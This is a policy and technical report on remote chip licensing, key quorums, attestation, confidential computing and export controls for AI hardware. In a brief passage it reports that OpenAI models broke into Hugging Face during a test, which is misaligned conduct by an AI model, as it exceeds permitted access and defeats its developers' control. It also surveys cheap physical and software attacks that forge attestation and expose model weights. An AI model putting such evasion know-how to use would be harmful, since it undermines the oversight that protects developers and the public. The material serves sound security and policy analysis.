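A government that held the only licensing key could use it against its opponents, for example by refusing licences to a company that criticised it or to a broadcaster that relied on AI, while keeping its own systems running. The more a country relies on AI, the more such a threat would matter. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing power could "entrench authoritarian regimes", and note that shared control only partly solves the problem, because every holder with a veto also gains great power.

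Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states. This rule, the 1-of-n quorum in the first row of the table, offers strong protection against this abuse because disabling a chip would require all of those states to refuse. But it is the weakest defence against theft, and it would not restrain AI development in any state that held a key, because that state could license its own chips. A 3-of-5 quorum restrains each state more but lets three of them act together against a fourth.

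Petrie and colleagues propose to limit what any key holder can take away. When a licence expired, a chip would fall back on a "baseline" instead of stopping. It could still work in a small cluster with a slow outside connection, or run models that the authorities had permanently approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic tool during a political dispute. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, and an approved model might turn out to be unsafe.

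An authoriser that did not know whose chips it was licensing could not easily single out an opponent, but it would also be unable to refuse licences for stolen chips.

Supporters of strict controls think going without them is more dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, concentrating power on an unprecedented scale. It acknowledges that enforcing limits may expand governments' powers but says safeguards could prevent misuse. This argument supports having some form of control, but it does not justify giving the key to a single government.

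Sastry and colleagues recommend legal safeguards such as court review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports. A court would have to act within days to help a company that has lost its licences, before the chips' allowances ran out. The law could require authorisers to give longer notice before refusing a particular customer, except in emergencies. The court would also need jurisdiction over enough key holders to form a quorum. In a 3-of-5 scheme, ordering two holders to sign would not restart the chips if the other three were abroad and unwilling to sign.

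## Protecting chips, keys and model weights from whoever holds the hardware

Key holders abroad can refuse to license a seized chip, but the new holder still has the chip and everything stored with it. A remote attacker can only send data to a machine and study the replies, and the owner can end the attack by disconnecting the machine. Someone with physical possession can open the case, remove the drives, swap parts, attach equipment between components and vary the voltage to cause faults. They can also disconnect the alarms and keep trying for months.

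The holder might want any of three things, and a lock on one does not protect the others.

| Target | What the holder gains | Main protection | What that protection leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to run the chip | Computing power for any program | Usage licences | Weights on the server's drives |
| Keys stored in the chip | The power to impersonate the chip or decrypt data meant for it | Protected circuits, and erasure after tampering | The chip's computing power |
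| Model weights | A copy of the model that runs on other machines | Encryption | The chips, which can run other models |

If thieves take a server whose accelerators need usage licences, the accelerators will not run, but the drives may contain an unencrypted model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte and fits on a single drive, so the thieves can run it on chips they already own. If the server instead has encrypted weights and chips that need no licence, the thieves cannot read the model but can use the chips to train another.

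### Verified start-up and attestation

Verified start-up, the signature check described earlier, stops a chip from running altered firmware. The holder can still run the genuine firmware and do anything it allows. A false alarm, such as one caused by a corrupted update, leaves the chip unusable until someone loads a good copy.

The genuine firmware may also have flaws. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, September 2026) describes how Krohn's team removed the limits on Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a restricted version of the A100 accelerator sold for cryptocurrency mining. The team unlocked the card's full computing speed and 64 gigabytes of memory, up from the 8 or 10 it was sold with. The limits were in the firmware, not in permanent changes to the chip. Usage licences enforced by firmware may be vulnerable to similar attacks, although the card belongs to an older generation and newer chips may be better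 protected.

Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what a machine is running. As the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. The verifier sends a nonce, and the chip replies with

report = Sign(chip's private key, fingerprints + nonce)

The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. The method depends on the chip's private key staying secret, even though the physical holder possesses it.

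When attestation fails, the verifier withholds whatever it would have sent, such as a decryption key, but the machine keeps running and the holder can still use the chip for other work. False alarms are most likely after a software update that nobody has added to the approved list, and they last until someone corrects the list.

A successful attestation does not show who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a company that builds on this technology, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the essay's author could run it on a server at home. The resulting Intel attestation would look just like one from a Google data centre. A thief who changed none of the software could therefore pass the check.

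### Encrypted memory and confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to keep a program's data secret from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a temporary key that the owner's software never receives, and blocks that software from reading or changing the program. The main products for server processors are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between the CPU and the GPU and among GPUs. The design is meant to protect the model's weights, users' questions and the model's answers while they are in the system. The GPU releases the keys for these links only after attestation succeeds.

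Memory encryption is always on, so it needs no alarm to trigger it and has no false alarms. If thieves unplug the server, the temporary key disappears and they cannot decrypt what was in memory. If occupiers keep the power on, the model keeps running and answers anyone its software accepts. Unless the software requires a login they do not have, the occupiers may be able to use the model without being able to copy it. Encryption also slows the machine somewhat and makes faults harder to diagnose.

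Outsiders have trouble judging how strong Nvidia's version is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of the system, notes that Nvidia supplies some components only as finished programs, without source code. The design also adds new protections to older parts that move data in several ways, each of which gives an attacker something else to try.

### Releasing the weights only to approved machines

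The temporary memory key is lost at every restart, so the stored copy of a model needs a longer-lasting key. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, by Confidential AI, a company that sells such systems, presents attestation as the way to decide which machines may have that key.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a key server at another site.
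2. A machine starts up and generates a temporary pair of keys in its protected memory.
3. The machine sends an attestation report that includes its temporary public key.
4. The key server checks the report. If it approves the machine and its software, it encrypts the weight key so that only the temporary private key can unlock it.
5. The machine recovers the weight key in protected memory and loads the model.

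The weight key acts like a usage licence for the model instead of the chip. If the developer tells the key server to refuse all requests, no other machine can load the weights, even if it has an encrypted copy. Machines that have already loaded the weights keep running until they restart. To stop those machines sooner, the developer can write the model's software to erase the weights unless the key server keeps renewing its permission. As with usage licences, the developer must then choose between a fast stop and tolerance of network faults.

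A key server that wrongly refuses healthy machines does no harm until they restart, but on a large cluster that happens soon. The Meta training run described earlier was interrupted about every 2.8 hours. If each restart needed the weight key, a half-day key server outage would almost certainly halt a run like that one.

The developer can also destroy every copy of the weight key. That makes all encrypted copies of the model, including stolen ones, permanently useless, but the developer loses the model too. It does not stop a thief who already has the key or an unencrypted copy.

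Key release also fails if the key goes to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a flaw in a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a customer check a genuine, protected server and then divert the customer's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of linking attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected working products, including Meta's system for private AI features in WhatsApp. A developer whose key server had the same flaw could send its weight key to thieves after a valid check.

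### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Physical attacks on confidential computing can be carried out with cheap equipment, although many companies that relied on the technology assumed that such attacks needed a well-funded laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tapped a server's memory for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, and report in *TEE.fail* that earlier research put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. KU Leuven puts the cost of its Battering RAM device at under 50 euros. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts worth $159, not counting research and labour.

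All four attacks in the table use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the rest of the server. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Products affected | Equipment cost | What they showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a signing key and forged attestations |
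| Battering RAM, September 2025 | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Extracted protected data, and on SGX could also change it |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; Nvidia's attestation indirectly | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines |
| DDRop, September 2026 | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Read and changed protected memory on TDX and forged attestations |

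The attacker needs brief physical access and control of the server's ordinary software. An outside hacker rarely has both, but a thief, an occupying force or a disobedient operator usually does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap attack takes about 45 minutes and TEE.fail 15, while Creative Collaboration's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) puts TEE.fail at three minutes.

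TEE.fail is the most important of the four for AI. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from the GPU. This let them pass Nvidia's check while running programs on an unprotected GPU. Data-centre accelerators have their memory sealed in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. But a customer has to trust the server's main processor to report which GPU it is connected to, and the forged Intel attestation removed that assurance. A developer's key server could then send the weights to a machine whose holder can read them, even if nobody has broken into the accelerator.

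One stolen attestation key can also do damage beyond the machine it came from. TEE.fail describes a stolen key that could sign false reports for any processor. The harm continues until verifiers learn of the theft and stop accepting the key.

The chip makers mostly replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel (2025) said WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it would not list them as a product vulnerability. It added that an optional mode on newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position and named the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through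 DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, and none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent, according to Creative Collaboration.

DDRop then showed that attacks that change data were still possible with the newer memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. Intel's stronger optional mode blocks part of the attack, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still make their own rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. They told Intel and AMD before publishing.

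The companies' position makes sense for a bank that worries about hackers but trusts the physical security of its cloud provider's building. It leaves little protection for a stolen server. Some new research on AI attestation also excludes physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about how a model was trained or run, treats interposers and swapped GPUs as out of scope.

### Attacks that need only software

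A holder who controls the server may not need an interposer. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host machine read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Those chips derive their attestation keys for each firmware version from that secret, so someone who has it could make an outdated machine appear fully patched.

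The published attacks on Nvidia GPUs mostly concern workstation cards. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which took over an entire computer through an RTX A6000 card in under 20 seconds. The researchers reported it to Nvidia and three cloud companies in November 2025, and Nvidia said it might update its security guidance. For a year Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory to defend against attacks that corrupt GPU memory. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports that a newer attack, GPUThor, casts doubt on that advice. Neither result shows that anyone has broken the confidential computing on Nvidia's data-centre accelerators.

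### What the attacks mean for usage licences

The main version of Petrie's security block, the licence-checking circuit, stores only a public key, so it contains no secret worth extracting. The interposer attacks would not unlock such a chip, because they do not forge signatures or alter circuits inside an accelerator.

Attackers would also have to do much more work, because using 10,000 locked chips would mean defeating the blocks in every one, whereas an attestation key taken from one machine can be used to attest for many others.

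A licensing scheme could still have the weaknesses of confidential computing if it relied on anything outside those circuits. If a chip kept its remaining allowance in the server's ordinary memory, for example, the holder might be able to restore an allowance they had already used through an attack similar to DDRop, which makes a processor accept old data as current. The allowance therefore has to stay inside the chip, as it does in Petrie's design.

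Forged attestation could also mislead the authoriser. Before issuing a licence, the authoriser may ask for a report showing which chip is requesting it, or whether the owner has used up previous licences. A holder with a stolen attestation key could forge this report to get licences for smuggled chips or to stockpile unused licences.

The attacks are also a reason to be cautious about estimates of the cost of defeating a security block, because the price of tapping server memory fell more than a hundredfold once a team tried to do it cheaply.

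### Enclosures that erase their keys

A protective enclosure might defend against someone who can touch the machine, if processor makers will not. The enclosure contains sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires, and a small battery that keeps them working without outside power. When someone cuts the mesh or opens the lid, a circuit erases the keys before the intruder can reach them.

The US government standard for devices that store cryptographic keys, FIPS 140-3, sets four levels of physical security.

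- **Level 1** requires ordinary production-quality parts and no defence against tampering.
- **Level 2** adds seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the device.
- **Level 3** requires a strong enclosure, and the device must erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- **Level 4** requires the device to detect an intrusion from any direction and erase the keys. It must also withstand attempts to cause errors with abnormal voltages or temperatures.

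Once its keys are erased, the machine can no longer pass attestation or decrypt stored weights. The accelerator's memory must also be cleared, because it holds any running model in usable form. The accelerator can still do other work unless it needs a usage licence or the enclosure disables it too, as the FlexHEG proposal allows.

False alarms would be routine in a large cluster, which is a strong argument for alarms that erase keys and leave the chips intact. With eight accelerators per server, 100,000 accelerators need 12,500 servers. If each server's enclosure gave one false alarm per century, the cluster would have 125 a year, or about one every three days. When an alarm only erases keys, a technician can inspect the server and load new ones. If it permanently disabled the server's accelerators, the operator would lose 1,000 of them a year.

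Most certified devices are small and run cool. An AI server gives off several kilowatts of heat, needs openings for cooling, power and network cables, and has parts that technicians must replace. Designers would have to enclose only part of the server, or give technicians an authorised way to open the enclosure.

Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, like the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reveal interference to inspectors without physically preventing it. That standard suits a country that wants to appear to comply with a treaty and would suffer politically for a broken seal. It does little after an open seizure, when everyone already knows who has the machines and the urgent question is whether the keys have been erased.

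### Guards, cameras and proof of custody

Guards are now the main barrier to interposer attacks on cloud servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a Google data centre with armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. A stranger would struggle to get in and attach a device to a server. A false alarm causes little disruption, perhaps a search and a brief lockdown.

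Guards protect the machines only against people their employer wants to keep out. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an interposer could be installed by data-centre insiders, through tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by the authorities. If guards surrender or obey a government order, everything in the building remains usable unless another defence takes effect.

A government might not need to enter the facility. The essay cites national security letters, US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that a government could obtain those keys from the chip maker and cooperation from the cloud company. With both, it could defeat confidential computing without any visible intrusion. However,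 it is far from clear that a demand for records could extend to signing keys.

Attestation does not show who holds a machine, so companies have begun adding separate evidence of custody. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, or check that a machine is in a trusted cloud. Intel has designed an endorsement in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Checking for this endorsement would expose a server that had always been in an attacker's garage.

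An endorsement remains valid until someone withdraws it, so it would not by itself reveal a seizure. A developer could require the guards to send a signed all-clear every hour, and have the key server stop releasing weights when one fails to arrive. This dead man's switch would need a duress code like the one suggested earlier for key holders, because captors could force the guards to keep sending the all-clear. A missed all-clear would do little harm if it blocked only new copies of the model, but much more if it also erased the running ones.

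### Instructions to the model itself

If every other layer fails, the holder has working chips and readable weights, and the last defence is the model's own conduct. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the model should behave, says that Claude should openly stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct.

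Even then, the constitution tells Claude not to deceive or sabotage the people running it, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. These limits matter because Claude could be wrong about its overseers, and a model that only refuses to work does less damage than one that actively resists. But they also mean a thief can retrain Claude to cooperate without the model resisting. A capable thief would probably try this first, since anyone with the weights can change them.

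The instruction also depends on Claude detecting that its weights have been stolen, which it can do only from its training and the information it receives. Thieves can copy the developer's usual instructions and send ordinary-looking requests, so nothing would appear to have changed. Any customer can also falsely claim that the weights have been stolen. If Claude acted on such claims too readily, a prankster could make it refuse to work in a hospital, which is a good reason to require strong evidence.

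A government takeover would be even harder to judge. Officials might show the model a genuine court order, a forged one, or a genuine order from a court whose authority is in dispute. Human key holders abroad could at least phone someone to check.

Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test without the usual safeguards, though OpenAI did not want them to. A developer can test how a model responds to a staged theft, but the model may behave differently in a real one.

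Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, focuses on obedience to human control. It requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Accepting shutdown helps when an authorised operator can still send a stop command, but a thief who wants to keep the model running will not send one. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

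## Remote disabling across borders: export rules, host states and the backdoor objection

American companies design most of the accelerators that train and run leading AI models, and many of those chips are in countries where American courts and police have no authority. The holder may be a local company, a local branch of an American company, or the host government. The exporting country can set conditions before the chips leave. After that, it relies on the holder's cooperation, any controls built into the chips, and the holder's wish to buy more.

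### What an export licence or contract can require

A company needs an export licence from the Commerce Department to ship advanced accelerators from the United States to many destinations. This legal permission is separate from the usage licences that a chip checks. The department can attach conditions to the export licence, and the seller can write matching terms into the contract.

| Condition | What it does if the holder cooperates | How a hostile holder can defeat it |
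|---|---|---|
| Approved operator | Keeps unknown firms away from the machines | Install a different operator |
| Guards and access controls | Keep out thieves and people with interposers | Order the guards to open the doors |
| Reports and inspections | Reveal missing chips | Falsify the reports and turn inspectors away |
| Location checks | Reveal chips that have moved | Disconnect the chips |
| Return on breach | Gives the seller a legal claim to the chips | Keep the chips |
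| Disabling on breach | Stops the chips | Block the stop command, or run the chips until their usage licences expire |

Only disabling can work against the holder's will, and only if the chips need usage licences, which no accelerator on the market does.

The biggest agreements of this kind are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules with American ones and to prevent the chips from being diverted. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department required strict security and reporting but published few details, and its announcement did not mention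 remote disabling.

Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft's agreement with G42 that year allowed Microsoft to seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts, and could pursue G42's assets in many countries. That gives G42 a good reason to comply, but an arbitration award would not itself turn off the chips.

### What a host state can do regardless

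A host state can keep the machines. When sanctions forced Western leasing companies to cancel their contracts with Russian airlines in March 2022, Russia passed a law that let the airlines re-register the aircraft and keep flying them. More than 400 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, were in the country. The owners had an undisputed right to get them back, but many spent the following years suing their insurers instead. Accelerators would be easier to keep than airliners because they can stay in the host state, while an airliner that flies abroad might be impounded by a foreign court.

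A government can also give orders to the staff without changing who owns the data centre. Local managers and guards can go to prison in their own country for refusing, whatever their employer's contract says. A foreign head office can lose control quickly. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took charge of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands. Nexperia's Chinese unit then told employees to follow local instructions and disregard those from headquarters. Data centre staff could also follow local orders while still sending normal-looking reports abroad.

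Cutting the link to the authoriser is easier still, since a government usually has power over the carriers that connect the site. This blocks stop commands, location checks and remote administration. Chips that needed usage licences would stop once their allowances ran out, but today's chips would keep running.

For now, the main reason for a host state not to seize AI hardware is its need for future supplies. A government that seized 35,000 accelerators would lose access to later generations, spare parts and probably new firmware. That loss would matter a great deal to a country that plans to expand its data centres for decades, but much less to one that is at war or needs the machines for only a few months.

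### Evidence of smuggling

Smuggling is a more common problem than seizure by governments. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not previously acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) adds that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

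Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang said the diversion happened at these later steps. He said the users of firms that rent out computing power are "not my customers", so Nvidia has trouble knowing who they are. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

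The testimony did not estimate the size of the trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document supporting the bill of the same name, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The true figure is very uncertain. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security gave 140,000 as the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

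Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but about smaller quantities. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Inspectors who relied on labels and paperwork would have missed these chips, but a check that queried the chips themselves might have found them.

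### Locating a chip by signal delay

Such a check can use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with a private key stored inside it and returns the result, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer 2 milliseconds after sending it a signal, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal there and back would take at least 17 milliseconds.

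Real networks are slower than this. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. These delays make the chip seem further away than it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the method to place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). For that precision, the answer would have to arrive in about half a millisecond, and every extra tenth of a millisecond would add 15 kilometres of uncertainty. A much looser check would show that a chip is not in China, the example CNAS gives.

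The holder can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a smuggler who left a relay computer in Malaysia to pass the questions on to a chip in Shenzhen would answer too late. Stealing the chip's private key would work better, because the computer in Malaysia could then sign the answers itself. The cheap attacks on server processors described earlier are a reason to take this threat seriously, although they did not extract a key from an Nvidia accelerator.

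A location check does not disable a chip. A smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet and use it offline, and the landmark server will show only that the chip has stopped responding. The missing response is still useful, because investigators can ask the registered owner to produce the chip and can block the owner's next order. But a chip may also stop responding because it is broken, switched off or in storage, so investigators need to follow up on each case.

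The method also does not detect remote use. A Chinese company that rents accelerators in a Malaysian data centre gets the computing power even though every chip passes its location check.

Nvidia has its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which it now requires foreign companies that specialise in renting out its chips to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that the software helps detect and prevent smuggling, but that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept it.

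### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make checks of this kind compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Negotiators have since put language from it into the annual defence bill, Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports. They released the bill on 8 December. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), it was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes.

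Huizenga set out detailed terms in June, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The options include:

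- periodic audits or stock counts at the approved site;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American-headquartered company or another body that the department considers reliable;
- location checks by signal delay.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in the Gulf might only have to certify that it still controls its chips, while a little-known reseller might have to accept location checks. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, and chips already abroad would apparently be covered only once they changed hands or moved.

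The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) It also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The Act would therefore not require the security blocks and licence-checking firmware described earlier.

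The June wording is weaker than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. It limits what the Act directs the department to do but leaves the department's other export powers intact. The department must also study ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, and may require "enhanced" mechanisms later. A future Secretary of Commerce could argue that choosing to require a remote switch under this discretion is different from being directed to require one.

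That argument would probably fail. An earlier version of the bill would have had the department consider mechanisms that degrade a chip's performance or shut it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. A court could infer from the removal of that language that Congress did not want such a switch. An explicit prohibition would settle the matter and reassure foreign buyers more.

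The bill has also become weaker against smuggling. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which summarised the bill for the March committee meeting, lists mandatory reporting of possible diversion. Under the June text, the department's rule only "may include" a reporting requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest owner time to rearrange the evidence. Rehman also calculates that enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, which would now mean the end of 2030.

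The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own location software in November makes his account easy to believe.

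### Nvidia's objection and China's complaint

China made a formal complaint before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a slower accelerator Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so its motives were mixed, but it could use the American proposals to justify its complaint.

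Nvidia denied the allegation and a few days later published the statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects any built-in control that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent.

- **Security.** A kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers, so that no one weakness can shut a system down.
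- **Dependence.** Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so misuse of a switch could endanger the public.
- **Consent.** Features such as "find my phone" are optional software under the user's control. A hardwired switch is more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.
- **Trust.** Buyers who suspect that a switch exists will stop trusting American technology.

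The dependence argument is the weakest, because the proposals concern data-centre accelerators and would not affect cars or scanners unless they rely on a data centre. The consent argument depends on what the buyer has agreed to. Nvidia itself sells software that slows a virtual machine when its licence lapses, and customers accept this because they know about it in advance.

The security argument is more serious, and security blocks address only part of it. Spreading thousands of them across a chip prevents an attacker from unlocking it by defeating just one. But every block needs licences from the same authoriser, so anyone who destroyed the authoriser's keys or kept it offline for long enough could stop all the chips that depend on it.

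Nvidia's example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. It scrambled telephone calls, but the government could unscramble them with a stored copy of each chip's key. Nvidia writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

The best-known flaw let users evade government access but did not expose anyone's calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data the government needed for access. A user could try the roughly 65,000 possible values until the chip accepted a false entry, then make encrypted calls that the government could not unscramble. Petrie's security blocks would resist this particular attack because they check full digital signatures and 128-bit nonces.

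The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks differ from the Clipper chip in other ways. They need no new hardware, cannot read what the chip is computing, and would run as a transparent process under the companies' control. A chip that failed a check would keep working. These are good answers to the charge that the Chip Security Act creates a backdoor, but they do not justify remote disabling, which the organisation says it also opposes.

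A suspicious buyer might still object that location checks make disabling easier to add. Both features need a secret key in each chip, trusted firmware and regular contact with an outside server. The Action Fund stresses that a software update can add location checks, and a later update could add a licence requirement. The buyer could refuse that update, but would then miss its security fixes.

### Whether shared keys would reassure a foreign buyer

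In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation argues that foreign users would fear a shutdown ordered by the US government itself. Better engineering cannot remove this objection. American officials worry that China could disable cranes in American ports and connected cars on American roads, and Castro expects other countries, including close allies, to feel the same about chips that Washington could shut down.

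The backdoor objection concerns lawful use of the switch, so protecting the key against thieves does not answer it. A fixed public key gives the buyer some assurance, because they can check who the authoriser is before purchase and nobody can later substitute another. But it also prevents the buyer from removing an authoriser that turns hostile. The manufacturer also still signs the chip's firmware and must obey its own country's laws.

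Two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury, each held half of every Clipper chip key, and both had to release their halves before the police could listen in. This shared control reassured few people because both agencies belonged to the same government.

A quorum of key holders from different countries would do better, but it has a limit whatever numbers are chosen. Suppose k of n holders must sign a usage licence and the host state controls h of the keys.

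- If h is at least k, the host state can license its own chips whatever the others decide, so the switch does not restrain it.
- If h is less than k, the other holders can stop its chips by all refusing to sign.

A host state is therefore either immune from a foreign shutdown or subject to one, and a quorum only changes how many others have to agree. With three of five signatures required, and one key each for the United States and the host state, Washington would need two of the other three holders to refuse as well. That is much better for the host state than an American veto, provided it trusts those three holders. A Gulf monarchy might accept Switzerland, India and Japan but reject three NATO members.

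### Switches that sellers already hold

Some sellers of expensive equipment reportedly have such a switch already. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that uses them to make most leading AI chips, could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability, and that it applied to machines costing around €200 million each.

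TSMC buys the machines and is reportedly one of the parties able to disable them. The switch is meant to be used against an invader and protects TSMC's interests, so the company has little reason to resist it. The machines also need frequent servicing and spare parts from ASML, so an occupier would struggle to keep them running even if no one disabled them. AI accelerators, by contrast, can work for years without a visit from the manufacturer.

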